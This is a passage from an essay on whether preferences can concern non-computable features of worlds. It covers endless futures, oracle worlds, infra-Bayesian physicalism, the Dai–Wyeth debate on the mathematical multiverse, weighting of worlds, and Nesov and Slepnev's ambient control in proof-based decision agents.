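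The mentalist can say that the agent wants p to run forever because that is what its thoughts are about. The agent has a definition of running forever that applies even to cases it can't check. The mentalist still has to explain why the agent's thoughts are about running forever rather than for some enormous number of steps. Part of the explanation must be how the agent reasons. Given a proof that p stops one step after 3^^^3, an agent that wants p to run forever will conclude that its wish has failed, while an agent that only wanted 3^^^3 steps would be satisfied.

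## Which non-computable features of a world might matter

An agent can want a program to run for ever, but few people would care much whether one does. We can test whether anything we care about is non-computable by asking what would be lost if a computable substitute replaced it. Suppose doctors in an oracle world use the box with two lamps to design drugs. If somebody swapped the box for a printed list of the answers the doctors were going to need, the same patients would recover. The value is in the recoveries, which are a computable pattern that the box only helps to cause.

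### Endless futures

Even a world without an oracle can have non-computable features that people might care about. Suppose a sailor who never ages is stranded on an island, and a computer in the nearest port runs some program p at one step a day. The harbour master will send a boat when p stops. A simple program can compute what happens on any given day. But the sailor gets home if and only if p eventually stops, so no program can determine, for every p, whether the sailor gets home.

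Many moral concerns work the same way if time has no end. Computer scientists classify claims about endless time because they have to check software that should run indefinitely. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) describes four main kinds: that something eventually happens (guarantee), always happens (safety), happens infinitely often (recurrence), or happens only finitely often (persistence). If a program can check what happens each day, these four kinds match the lower levels of the arithmetical hierarchy.

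| Concern | In terms of days | Kind | Level | After finitely many days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is eventually rescued | There is a day when it happens | Guarantee | Σ1 | We may know that it is true |
| Nobody is ever enslaved | It holds on every day | Safety | Π1 | We may know that it is false |
| The suffering ends for good | There is a day after which nobody suffers | Persistence | Σ2 | Still open |
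| There are infinitely many good days | After every day there is another good one | Recurrence | Π2 | Still open |
| Some family has infinitely many good days | There is a family that, after every day, has another good one | None of the four | Σ3 | Still open |

(The last concern is only as hard as the one above it if the number of families is limited, since one of them must then have infinitely many good days if all of them together do.)

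"The suffering never ends" could mean that someone suffers every day, which is a Π1 claim and is refuted by one day's relief. It could also mean that suffering always comes back, however long the relief lasts, which is a Π2 claim. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) defines claims like these in terms of the finite beginnings of a history. A safety claim holds if every beginning passes some test, so one failure refutes it. A persistence claim holds if only finitely many beginnings meet some condition, which no single beginning can settle.

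*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) notes that the levels form a strict hierarchy, so each level brings in harder questions than the one below. Suppose a town's computer runs p on the number 1, then on 2, and so on, moving to the next number only when a run finishes, and the town holds a feast after each finished run. There will be infinitely many feasts if and only if p stops on every input, and even the owner of the box with two lamps could not always find out whether it does.

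Choices can make the question harder still. Suppose a community can wait as long as it likes before starting a festival, and starting on day n gives it exactly n good days. It can have any finite number of good days, but no plan gives it infinitely many. So showing that every finite number is possible doesn't show that an infinite number is. *Restricted Chase Termination* (2025) proves that, for machines that can choose between several next steps, the question whether some run visits a given state infinitely often lies outside the whole arithmetical hierarchy. In the proof, a machine guesses a path through a tree and enters the given state each time it confirms another step. Some run enters that state infinitely often if and only if the tree has an infinite branch. To state this, we need to quantify over entire infinite sequences of choices, and no number of "there is a day" and "for every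 day" clauses can replace that.

A long future alone doesn't make the questions in the table non-computable. If a program knows that a world will end, it can answer them all by running the world to its end, even if it doesn't know in advance when that will be.

The difficulty also affects anyone who thinks that a good day counts the same whenever it comes. Suppose a utility function is computable, and therefore continuous, and never changes when two days swap places. Compare a history with no good days to one with a single good day. We can move the good day as late as we like without changing the utility, and the later it comes, the longer the two histories agree. By continuity, their utilities must be equal, so the good day is worth nothing. A similar argument shows that changing any one day of any history makes no difference. It follows that a computable utility function that treats all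 days alike must give every history the same utility.

In these examples, the computable days together determine the non-computable fact. If every day stays the same, so does whether the boat ever comes. Someone who cares only about individual days, and about each equally, ends up with a non-computable preference as a by-product. But a person who wants life never to die out cares about the whole history, because no single day can satisfy that preference.

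### Minds that use an oracle

An engineer in an oracle world might have the box wired to her brain, so that when she thinks of a program she knows whether it stops. Could her experience differ from that of every computable mind?

Suppose she lives for a hundred years and can't hold in mind a program longer than a million bits. Then she could wonder about only finitely many programs, and a finite table can hold the right answer for each. Someone with the same brain, wired to the table instead of the box, would have the same thoughts as she does. They would also match her in every situation she might have been in, because the table covers the questions she could have asked but didn't.

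The table would have about 10^301,030 entries. Yudkowsky, in *Unphysically large finite computer* (2016), suggests that clever engineering might get about 10^100 computations out of our universe, so nobody could build the table here. But an ordinary program can contain any finite table. If experience depends only on how a mind processes its inputs, and the box's answers count as inputs, then the engineer feels nothing that a computable mind couldn't feel.

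There are two ways she might still differ. If she lived for ever and went through all programs in order, no program could produce her whole stream of experience, though some program could produce any finite stretch of it. Or the oracle might be part of her thinking. Suppose that, to answer a question about all whole numbers, she consciously considers every one of them in the space of a second, as an accelerating machine might. A table would supply the same answer without the infinitely many thoughts that led to it. Whether those thoughts would feel like anything, and whether the feeling would be new, depends on how experience arises from physical processes, which nobody knows. (If Penrose were right about the brain, human experience might already be of this kind.)

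Uncertainty about her experience is a poor reason to ignore her welfare. If she breaks her leg, the pain might not involve the oracle, and anyone who counted her computable twin's pain but not hers would need to explain why. The harder moral question is how to compare familiar experiences with one that has infinitely many parts. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai lists how to value strange processes and entities in other universes among the philosophical problems we could easily get wrong.

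### More lives and longer ones

Dai's main concern in that essay is the quantity of value. Total utilitarians, who want the sum of welfare to be as large as possible, may be disappointed that our universe can't support 3^^^3 human lifetimes or infinite computation. Dai suggests they look for ways to influence universes that can. Some of these might contain halting oracles, and a hypercomputer that finishes infinitely many steps in two minutes could run infinitely many lives in that time.

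But an ordinary computer that runs for ever could host the same lives. It could simulate one second of the first life, then another second of the first and one of the second, and so on, so that each life eventually gets all the time it needs. The people inside would notice no interruption. So neither an infinite population nor a very large finite one requires hypercomputation. Unlike the ordinary computer, though, the hypercomputer finishes, and its owner can then find out whether any of those lives went badly and perhaps make amends. This may be valuable, but the amends themselves could be an ordinary computable life.

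One commenter agreed with Dai that richer universes could be worth orders of magnitude more than ours, but doubted that people can care about a number like 3^^^3 in proportion to its size. A second commenter doubted that richer universes could be worth even orders of magnitude more. Dai asked the second commenter to imagine that our universe is equally likely to support 10^120 operations or 10^(10^120). Dai estimated that, within the part of Dai's own moral outlook that cares about wasted resources, more than 80% would consider the larger universe at least a hundred times as good. The second commenter would have said 50% or 60%, and thought that the parts of us that care about our own universe would keep much of their influence.

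If an agent halves a world's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description, making its concern grow very slowly with population doesn't make expected value converge. Suppose N happy people have value u(N), where u is computable and grows without limit, however slowly. Let m be the largest number that any program of k bits prints. A slightly longer program can compute m and then search for the smallest population whose value is at least m. A world with that population has weight 2^−k, up to a constant factor, so it adds about m/2^k to the expected value. As k increases, m outgrows every computable function of k, so these contributions become arbitrarily large.

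To keep its expectations finite, the agent must either cap how much population can matter or let its concern grow more slowly than every unbounded computable function. No program can evaluate a concern that grows that slowly. A cap avoids this problem for populations, but preferences about endless futures can still be non-computable, as in the button example, where the utilities were only 10 and −10.

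### Mathematics for its own sake

Some mathematical facts or structures may be valuable even if they affect no one. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. Someone with similar views might think a wave whose height is exactly Omega makes a world better.

It is hard to see what Omega's later digits contribute. A wave that matches Omega to a googol places and then continues with 0s would have the same effects on any observer with instruments of limited accuracy. Someone could consistently value only the real Omega, as an art collector may refuse a perfect forgery, and that value would lie in the non-computable feature. But few people have such a preference, and most of the usual reasons for admiring Omega apply to its definition and the theorems about it, which are short and can exist in any world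 with mathematicians.

Mathematical truth is different because it doesn't vary from world to world. Suppose a community of mathematicians devotes itself to set theory and hopes that the axioms are consistent. We can't compare a world in which they are consistent with an otherwise identical world in which they aren't. But we can ask how bad it would be to discover a contradiction, or how bad it would be if there were one and nobody ever found it. Someone who thinks an undiscovered contradiction would make the mathematicians' work less worthwhile cares about whether the axioms are consistent, which is a Π1 fact, while someone who minds only the mathematicians' disappointment cares about a computable pattern in their lives.

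### If only computations matter

One response to all these candidates is that only computations matter, wherever they run. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, makes this view precise. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives a recent version.

The theory starts with a finite set Γ of "computational universes". Each member γ assigns a result to every computation under consideration, and most members get some results wrong. The members compatible with a given history of the physical universe form a set α. If every member of α gives the same result for a computation, that computation runs somewhere in the physical universe. For example, if somebody multiplies 7 by 9 on a working calculator, every member of α must give 63. If some members of α give 63 and others give 42, nothing in the physical universe depends on the answer.

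The agent's preferences are a loss function L(γ, α), where lower is better. The loss can depend on which computations run and what they output, but on nothing else about the physical world. People affect it through the computations their brains carry out. Ogren's example is a program that describes all of someone's neurons, together with a precise description of what they see and feel. The engineer's experience fits this scheme if the colours of her lamps are among the inputs. The program for the rest of her brain is then ordinary, although no program computes the colours in general.

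Under the original theory, running more computations could never make things worse, an awkward consequence called monotonicity. Suppose a program simulates a day in someone's life that turns out either happy or miserable. We might want the losses in the second column below, but an agent built on the original theory would act as if its losses were those in the third.

| What happens | Loss we want | Loss the agent acts on |
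|---|---|---|
| The program runs, and the day is happy | −1 | −1 |
| The program runs, and the day is miserable | 1 | 1 |
| It doesn't run, but the day would have been happy | 0 | 0 |
| It doesn't run, but the day would have been miserable | 0 | 1 |

The last row differs because the original theory could establish that a computation was running but never that it wasn't, since a closer look at the physical world might always reveal it in some small detail. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the act with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Because it has to assume that the miserable day may be running anyway, it sees no benefit in preventing it. For such an agent, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome and adding a separate world full of misery never makes things worse, though most people would reject both conclusions.

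Ogren's revision changes the step that works out from physics which computations are running. Roughly, among the possibilities that fit the agent's beliefs, the revised step keeps those in which the fewest computations run. The agent can then conclude that a program isn't running, and its loss function can assign a higher loss to a miserable day than to no day at all.

The drawback is that more information can now introduce possibilities that the agent had ruled out. For example, a program might have two possible results while the physical universe has only one possible state. If the agent knows nothing about how they are related, the revised theory implies that the program isn't running. If the agent learns that the result is 1, the theory implies that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair and expected it to interfere with learning in some way. Ogren considers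 the lack of a theory of learning for these agents the biggest remaining gap, so nobody yet knows how serious the drawback is.

The revision removes a strong moral objection to the theory but leaves no obvious place for endless futures. With a finite Γ, the loss function is a finite table, which is always computable. Ogren expects the theory to extend to infinitely many computations. Even then, each γ assigns a result to programs that never stop. Ogren calls these results meaningless but harmless, because they amount to "if this program stops, it prints such and such". Γ leaves out whether the program stops, and the colour of a lamp in an oracle world would depend on that fact. The agent could still care about each day separately by using a program that computes that day, but "infinitely many good days" would need a discontinuous function of all those results together.

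### Leaving the subject of preference open

Nesov thinks we shouldn't decide in advance what kind of thing preferences are about. He once assumed, as Dai did, that they could always be about the behaviour of programs. This seemed natural because a programmed agent's preferences must ultimately determine what its own program does. Dai had proposed a utility function over the histories of all possible programs, which would cover every conceivable preference except those about non-computable universes.

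Nesov changed his mind when he began to treat the consequences of a decision as logical theories. A theory can describe structures that no program generates, and there may be no way to translate a preference about such a structure into one about programs. The structures an agent cares about also need not be worlds in the usual sense, since they may have no time in them and need not contain the agent. On this view, the physical world is one mathematical structure among others. Nesov suggested to one critic that he cared a tiny amount about Middle-earth with halting oracles, although it doesn't exist.

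The critic replied that preferences about infinite abstractions would add all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. He added that evolution shaped human decision-making in one clear reality, so there may be no unique way to extend our goals to every mathematical structure. Small differences in how we describe the problem might then lead to completely different choices. Nesov also found this daunting. He had hoped to avoid it by considering only programs, but thought his investigation had led him back to the harder problem. Another reply in the discussion was that we should only find out what human goals already are, not extend them.

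Kosoy and Ogren have a practical reason to fix in advance what loss functions are about. If all agents have loss functions over the same things, it is easy to define when two agents have the same preferences, which matters to people who want an AI to share a user's goals. But this doesn't show that human preferences can be expressed as loss functions of this kind. The argument about treating all days alike suggests that some can't, since it rules out a computable utility function for a common moral view. Nesov's position allows for such preferences, but it gives no method for discovering which structures a person cares about or how much.

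### Finite purposes and unverifiable values

A sceptic might say that people never mean "for ever", because human purposes developed in short lives. Someone who hopes that humanity will never die out may only hope that it lasts a very long time. This is probably true of many people. Someone whose concern fades steadily with distance in time has a computable preference, and nobody has to make a choice today that depends on whether the future lasts for ever or for a googol years.

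Some people would refuse to name a date after which extinction would no longer matter. A cut-off at a googol years would be an extra assumption, and they would find it arbitrary. Their concern is about endless time because they have no reason to stop at any particular date. They can't imagine infinitely many years, but that doesn't seem to matter, because they can't imagine a googol either.

Another objection is that a value is empty if nothing could ever show that someone has achieved it. This objection doesn't apply to every concern about endless futures. The sailor will know if the boat comes. Nobody can observe that slavery never returns, but people would know if it did. Observation can neither confirm nor refute the claims in the last three rows of the first table, the only ones for which this is true, and even those may have proofs. If a town's law requires a feast every seventh day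 and nothing can ever change that law, a two-line argument proves that there will be infinitely many feasts.

People also care about many things they will never find out, such as what happens to their children after they die. Ogren considers it an advantage of physicalist agents that they can care about people nobody is observing. These cases differ from an endless future because somebody could in principle check on the children. The objection is right about conduct when there is no evidence or proof either way, because the preference then gives the agent nothing to act on. But the same preference can guide other choices. If the townspeople want infinitely many feasts and can choose between the seventh-day law and the computer that runs p, they have a good reason to choose the law.

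## Whether non-computable worlds should count at all

The townspeople who want endless feasts care about their own town, and nothing in it requires an oracle. Someone who cares about the patients in an oracle world has the further problem that those patients may not exist. If our universe is computable, oracle worlds can matter to a decision only if other worlds exist, or if worlds that don't exist deserve some weight anyway. Several vast collections of other worlds have been proposed, but only some of them could contain a halting oracle.

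### Every structure or every program

A mathematical structure is a collection of abstract elements with relations between them. The twelve hours on a clock face form one, in which 9 plus 5 gives 2. The names of the elements don't matter, so a clock with letters instead of numbers has the same structure. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), the physicist Max Tegmark argued that our physical world is a mathematical structure, not just described by one. If so, it is hard to say why this structure should be physically real when others are not. Tegmark concluded that they all are, and that any structure containing self-aware beings will seem real to them.

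Tegmark also considered the narrower view that a structure is real only if programs guaranteed to halt can evaluate all its relations. He worried that a relation no program can evaluate might not be properly defined. The narrower view avoids a paradox, because the collection of all computable structures is not a computable structure, so it doesn't contain itself. But it fits badly with current physics, because almost every successful theory uses real numbers, most of which are non-computable.

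Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, started from programs instead, imagining a Great Programmer who runs all of them on one big computer. The programs take turns, like the simulated lives described earlier, so every moment of every computable world is eventually computed. Schmidhuber takes "possible" to mean "computable", so this collection contains no oracle worlds.

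A wider collection appears in Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, from 2000. It includes every limit-computable history, meaning one that a program can print if it may correct each symbol finitely many times. The history of a world that contains the box with two lamps is one of these. The program starts with every lamp red, as in the guessing procedure for halting, and whenever it switches a lamp to green it also rewrites everything that followed from the mistake. Any finite stretch of history depends on finitely many lamps, so it eventually stops changing. (Schmidhuber himself came to favour a narrower collection, which gives little weight to worlds that take a long time to compute.)

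| Collection | Worlds it contains | Oracle worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's computable worlds | Histories that some program prints | None |
| Schmidhuber's describable worlds | Histories that some program settles on after corrections | Worlds with the two-lamp box, but none with a stronger box that also covers programs consulting the first |
| Tegmark's computable structures | Structures whose relations halting programs can evaluate | None |
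| Tegmark's full collection | All mathematical structures | All of them, if non-computable relations count as well defined |

Tegmark has not settled the condition in the last row. In *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, Tegmark (2026) considers four functions: the next prime after a number, the next pair of twin primes, the halting function, and the doubling of a real number. He leaves open which of them are well enough defined to belong to a mathematical structure. The halting function has a definite value in every case if "this program never stops" is always either true or false. Most mathematicians accept that it is, but finitists, who recognise only what can be constructed in finitely many steps, do not. A strict finitist would therefore consider the box with two lamps incoherent.

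The narrower collections still include worlds with some of the non-computable facts that people might care about. The stranded sailor's world, for example, is computable day by day, so it belongs to all four collections. So leaving out oracle worlds doesn't make preferences about endless futures pointless.

### Dai's argument for the whole collection

In 2025, Wei Dai discussed the mathematical multiverse online with Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in algorithmic information theory, which studies how short the descriptions of things can be. Wyeth had criticised updateless decision theory for judging policies from a standpoint of near-total ignorance about the world. Dai didn't defend the whole theory, but thought the multiverse was a powerful reason to want something like it. Dai's argument has four steps:

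1. The collection of all worlds is simpler than almost any single world in it.
2. Simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, so it is more natural to suppose that the whole collection exists.
3. Nothing we could observe would make this hypothesis negligible, and no known philosophical argument does so either. We therefore have to consider it when we make decisions.
4. We should prefer Tegmark's collection to Schmidhuber's, in case non-computable worlds exist too.

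The reason for step 1 is easiest to see with numbers. A very short program can print every thousand-digit number, but most thousand-digit numbers have no description much shorter than themselves. Schmidhuber notes that a very short program can likewise run all computable worlds, while most individual worlds need a long one. Tegmark roughly estimates that describing the universe as we see it might take 10^100 bits. Describing every region of space with our laws and any starting conditions might take about 1,000 bits, since the description wouldn't have to say which region is ours. Describing the collection of all structures would take no bits, because there would be nothing to choose.

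Wyeth objected that step 1 is circular. "Run every program" is a short instruction for a universal computer, and Dai seemed to be using the same kind of computer to judge whether the world is a universal computer. Wyeth trusts the universal prior's predictions because theorems show how good they are, but sees no reason to treat it as a description of what exists. Dai replied that any measure of simplicity will make some infinite collections simpler than their members unless it penalises size, and that our universe is so wastefully large that it doesn't look like the product of such a penalty. Dai invited Wyeth to propose a measure without this feature. Wyeth didn't, and agreed that a collection can be simpler than everything in it.

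Dai's reply is convincing for computable worlds, but less so for the full collection, which no program generates. Dai appealed to "some generalization" of program length that would cover non-computable worlds too, but Dai's set-theoretic candidate cannot cover every such world, as shown earlier. The phrase "all mathematical structures" is a complete description only for someone who already knows what counts as a structure.

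### The cost of finding ourselves

Wyeth's objection to step 2 comes from Marcus Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), which considers the string 1 10 11 100 101..., a list of the whole numbers in binary. Any finite record of our universe can also be written as a string of 0s and 1s, so it appears somewhere in the list. The list is therefore a perfect theory of everything with a very short description. But we can't use it to predict anything unless we know our place in it, and stating that place takes about as many digits as the record itself.

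Hutter's remedy is to count the observer's location as part of the theory. According to *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), we should minimise

length(theory) + length(instructions for locating the observer).

Suppose that the shortest program for our universe has 1,000 bits, and the program that runs all computable worlds has 20. A theory on which only our universe exists then takes 1,000 bits to specify. A theory on which all computable worlds exist takes 20 bits, plus about 1,000 more to identify ours. (Specifying our location within our universe takes the same number of bits on both theories.) The single-universe theory is therefore 20 bits shorter, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one in its favor.

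This objection to step 2 seems right, but it also supports step 3. The two theories predict the same observations, so no observation that fits both can change the odds. Wyeth accepted that reasons of this kind make the hypothesis hard to rule out. Whether one chance in a million is negligible depends on what is at stake. The figure of 20 bits depends on the programming language, and a different language would raise or lower the odds.

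Theories of a single universe can also need extra information to specify the observer's location. Hutter points out that astronomers added such information when they moved the Earth from the centre of the universe to an orbit round one star among billions. They accepted the addition because the new theory made the laws simpler. A collection of all worlds may not have enough benefit to justify the extra information, since we still need to find the laws of our own world before we can predict anything.

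Dai's other reason to believe in many worlds was that our universe seems fine-tuned for intelligent life. Wyeth doubted that physicists can know what would be alive in a universe with very different constants, and suggested that a deeper theory might determine the constants. Even if fine-tuning is real, it is evidence only for worlds with different constants, and those could all be computable.

### Could anything rule the multiverse out?

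Wyeth expected that a superintelligence could dismiss the multiverse, mostly through better philosophical reasoning but perhaps also through evidence. If no simple program could produce our universe, we would have less reason to think that it belongs to a collection of programs weighted by simplicity. Dai asked how even a superintelligence could be confident that no mathematical theory describes our universe, when there are infinitely many candidates. Wyeth's evidence would count against Schmidhuber's collection more than Tegmark's. If we became convinced that our universe was non-computable, we would have more reason to take other non-computable worlds seriously.

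Wyeth similarly argued that our best current theories are computable but wrong or incomplete, so it seems presumptuous to suppose that we live in one of infinitely many computer simulations. Dai agreed, and gave this as a reason for preferring Tegmark's collection. Dai thinks our universe looks computable, so step 4 is a precaution, not a claim to have found evidence of oracle worlds.

The objection Wyeth considered more important than any of these was that people invented the idea of a space of all programs to help them reason about the one world they live in, and it might be a mistake to project this tool onto reality. Dai asked for an example of a metaphysical theory that doesn't look like a projection. Wyeth suggested theism, which he thinks is wrong for other reasons, but Dai replied that the idea of a world made by an intelligent being could also be a projection of our minds. Wyeth's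 objection explains how people could come to believe in the multiverse even if it didn't exist. But it gives no reason to think the multiverse doesn't exist, so it leaves us with whatever credence we had before we heard Dai's argument.

Wyeth also argued that agents who care about the multiverse would lose out locally to agents who care only about our universe. This is probably true if they devote a lot of resources to distant worlds, as it would be of agents who devoted a lot of resources to art. His argument helps predict which agents are likely to become powerful, and so which ones we should worry about, but it doesn't show that the other worlds are unreal or that caring about them is a mistake.

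Wyeth put his credence at around 33% that our universe is part of a simulation that runs every program, or of something similar, such as an infinite mathematical multiverse in which simpler worlds have more reality. He later connected this figure to the chance that we live in a typical, and therefore simple, computable universe. Most of the 33% may therefore belong to collections of worlds without halting oracles, so it is not his credence that such oracles exist. He was also fairly confident, at somewhat under two-thirds, that taking the hypothesis seriously is a mistake a superintelligence would see through, though he said the discussion had begun to shift his intuitions towards Dai's view.

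### What would look non-computable

Dai saw nothing in our universe that looks non-computable, and was puzzled that Wyeth doubted whether it is a simple program. Wyeth asked what a non-computable phenomenon would look like, apart from being mysterious. Dai answered that it would be some kind of oracle, not necessarily for halting, that we couldn't break down into elementary interactions that each look computable.

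Wyeth thought this was the wrong thing to expect. Measurements of a particle's spin might look like fair coin tosses even if their true probabilities were non-computable. For example, the nth particle might have a 50.1% chance of spinning up if the nth binary digit of Omega is 1, and 49.9% if it is 0. No program can predict Omega's digits better than chance, so none could tell these results from coin tosses, however many it saw. Someone with the right oracle could predict the spins slightly better than chance.

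The example shows that the absence of visible oracles is weak evidence that our universe is computable. But the inhabitants of that world couldn't use the particles as an oracle to find out whether a program halts, because they wouldn't know which results to trust or even that there was anything to find. What Dai described would matter more to them, and we have seen nothing like it.

A simulation that runs every program can also contain something that looks like an oracle. One of Dai's examples was a bank of computers that copies itself at every step and feeds a 0 to one copy and a 1 to the other. If these digits set the colours of the lamps, then after a thousand steps one copy has seen a thousand correct lamps, and along one endless line of copies the lamps are always correct. But no law makes them correct, and each time a copy that has seen only correct lamps splits in two, one of the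 two sees a wrong lamp next.

### Carlsmith on leaving worlds out

A supporter of the universal prior can avoid the issue by giving non-computable worlds no probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found that hard to justify in a 2021 discussion of this prior. The prior rules out every non-computable world before we have seen any evidence, even though its supporters usually recommend it because it doesn't rule anything out without a reason. There are mathematically coherent models of hypercomputation, and there is some debate about whether our own physics is computable.

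Carlsmith wasn't persuaded by the argument that we should ignore non-computable worlds because no finite brain could predict anything in them. He pointed out that no finite brain can compute the universal prior either, yet its supporters say useful things about it. He added that much of what matters might happen in non-computable worlds, so we could lose a lot by ignoring them.

He preferred to say that the universal prior determines only how to divide whatever credence we give to computable worlds. This is more honest than assigning zero credence to non-computable worlds, but it leaves open how much credence to give them and how to divide it among them.

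### Why some worlds must count less

There is no standard way to weight all mathematical structures. Tegmark once suggested giving them equal weight, but Schmidhuber pointed out that this is impossible. If infinitely many worlds each have the same positive weight, the total is infinite. If the weights add up to one, only finitely many worlds can have a weight above any given positive number. For example, at most a thousand can have a weight of 0.001 or more.

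The weights therefore have to get smaller eventually, but this doesn't determine which worlds get the large ones. Carlsmith imagines assigning a probability to every program, then having a gust of wind shuffle the probabilities. The new assignment would satisfy the requirement just as well. Assigning weights across the full mathematical multiverse is even harder, because it has more structures than any set can contain, and at most countably many of them can have positive weight.

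**Weighting by description length** is the most popular answer. Each extra bit in a world's shortest description halves its weight. The weights depend on the choice of language, as they do in the universal prior. David Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), gives the example of a universal computer on which "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a very short program. Enough evidence would eventually correct for this, but he has to decide now whether to open the door. No evidence can correct the choice for worlds that nobody will ever observe. Tegmark saw no obvious candidate for the right encoding. He also noted that it might matter whether two descriptions of the same structure count once or twice, and no program can always tell whether two descriptions are of the same structure. Describing oracle worlds takes a language richer than a programming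 language, which leaves even more choices to make.

Nesov thinks the weights are part of an agent's preferences. If so, there is no correct measure to find, since agents can care about different things. Dai had come to a similar view in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), after considering whether the weights might instead be beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one lives in, or degrees of reality. Each of these seemed to need a fact favouring some worlds before anyone had observed anything, and Dai couldn't find one. Treating the weights as how much we care about each world is arbitrary too, but we are used to values being arbitrary.

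One commenter objected that he could then choose to care only about worlds where everything goes his way. Dai answered that people don't in fact have such preferences. He asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real. If you wouldn't, you probably already care more about simple worlds. This explains why most people wouldn't change their behaviour, but on this view someone who did care only about lucky worlds would be making no mistake. Carlsmith is also sceptical of treating the extra weight on simple worlds as a matter of how much we care about them, at least when people do so as an afterthought. If probabilities are really preferences, most of what we say about evidence and belief needs rethinking.

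A third answer is to count only what exists. Another of Nesov's critics favoured this, and suggested keeping updateless decision theory but adding a notion of which worlds are real. This fits the way most people make decisions, and doesn't require them to care about fictional worlds such as Middle-earth. But it still requires weights, because an agent that is unsure what exists needs a credence for each possibility. The same critic admitted that even a slim chance that another world exists might make people take notice of it.

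### The hospital and the monument

Suppose an agent can pay for either a hospital that will save ten people or a monument that will save nobody. In an oracle world, a ruler runs a copy of the agent's program and will cure a billion people of a fatal disease if the copy chooses the monument. Assume that the agent's choice determines what the copy does, and ignore other rulers who might reward the hospital. The agent should then choose the monument if one life in the oracle world counts for more than a hundred-millionth of a life in the agent's own world.

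| How the agent weights worlds | Weight of a life in the oracle world | Value of the monument, in lives at home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 0 | 0 | Hospital |
| Description length in arithmetic, oracle world 20 bits longer | 1/2^20 | About 954 | Monument |
| Description length in arithmetic, oracle world 30 bits longer | 1/2^30 | About 0.9 | Hospital |
| Preference, caring a thousandth as much | 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | Monument |
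| Preference, caring only about home | 0 | 0 | Hospital |
| Only what exists, certain that the oracle world does not | 0 | 0 | Hospital |
| Only what exists, one chance in a million that it does | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 | Monument |

If worlds are weighted by description length, the decision depends on ten bits, and a change of language could easily add or remove that many. Unless the agent has a reason for its choice of language, its decision is as arbitrary as that choice. If weights are preferences, agents that choose differently needn't disagree about any fact. Under the third answer, an agent usually chooses the hospital, but only if it is at least 99.999999% sure that the oracle world and its ruler don't exist.

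## How an agent can control a mathematical definition

The example of the hospital and the monument relied on the assumption that the agent's decision determines what a copy of its program does in the ruler's world. This is easy to accept for an exact copy, but the ruler might instead run a different program that always gives the same answer as the agent's, or consult a number that mathematicians can define but nobody can compute. In 2010 Vladimir Nesov described how a decision could determine the outcome in cases like these, starting with a program that seems to leave the agent nothing to control.

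### A program with no inputs

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, writes Newcomb's problem, the one with the two boxes and the predictor, as a program. Let an output of 1 mean that the agent takes only box B, and an output of 2 that it takes both boxes. The program works like this:

1. Put $1,000 in box A.
2. Run the predictor. If it outputs 2, leave box B empty. Otherwise put $1,000,000 in it.
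3. Run the agent. If it outputs 2, print the total in both boxes. Otherwise print what is in box B.

The program takes no input, so its code alone determines what it prints. Nesov calls this a constant program. The agent and the predictor are constant programs too. The predictor outputs the same number as the agent but may compute it in a completely different way, just as one student might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time while another multiplies 50 by 101.

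Nesov would rather state the problem as two definitions, one of the agent and one of the thing to be controlled, and let the agent work out how they are related. He thinks it is a mistake to treat step 3, where the agent runs, as the one place where the agent controls the result. If we vary the agent's output there and hold everything else fixed, taking both boxes always adds $1,000, which is the causal theorist's answer. Another version of the program takes the agent's action as an explicit input and keeps the predictor inside the code. The winnings then look like a function of that input alone, although they depend just as much on the prediction.

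### Proving what would follow

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev had already designed an agent that can do this, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. The agent has its own source code and that of the world program. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent outputs a, the world outputs u". When the search ends, it outputs the a from the proved statement with the largest u. Nesov calls these statements "moral arguments" because proving one can justify an action, but they have nothing to do with ethics.

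In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent first has to prove that the predictor's output always equals its own. It can then prove that the world prints 1,000,000 if the agent outputs 1, and 1,000 if the agent outputs 2. Neither proof requires the agent to know what it will output. The agent compares the two numbers and outputs 1, so the world prints 1,000,000.

One of those two moral arguments has an impossible premise. The agent is a fixed program that outputs 1, so "the agent outputs 2" is mathematically false, like "7 is even". In standard logic a falsehood implies everything, so "if the agent outputs 2, the world prints five trillion" is also true. What stops the agent from proving this and outputting 2?

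Suppose the agent found proofs that outputting 2 leads to both 1,000 and 2,000. Together they would prove that outputting 2 leads to a contradiction, so with a few more lines the agent could prove that outputting 2 leads to any sum at all. It would then output 2 to get the largest sum it had found. But anyone could prove in ordinary arithmetic that the agent outputs 2, by following its program step by step, so arithmetic would contain a contradiction. Therefore, if arithmetic is consistent and the search does not end just before those extra lines, the agent finds at most one outcome for each action.

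The agent can't find out its own decision early in its search. If it proved that it would output 1, it could prove anything about what would happen if it output 2, and it would then output 2. One commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that the agent could prove what it will do only at the very end of its search, when it has no time left to use the proof. This ignorance makes the alternatives look like coherent possible worlds. The world in which the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 is contradictory, but the agent can reason about it without deriving the contradiction. Nobody has to describe that world in advance or say how good it would be.

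Once the agent has acted, the moral argument it acted on has a true premise, and therefore a true conclusion. In this sense the agent has controlled the output of a program with no inputs. Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent exerts it from anywhere facts depend on its decision, not from one location. He calls the corresponding theory of choice ambient decision theory.

### From programs to axioms

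Slepnev's agent only proves things about the world program and never runs it. In a second post that year, Nesov concluded that the outcome does not have to come from a program.

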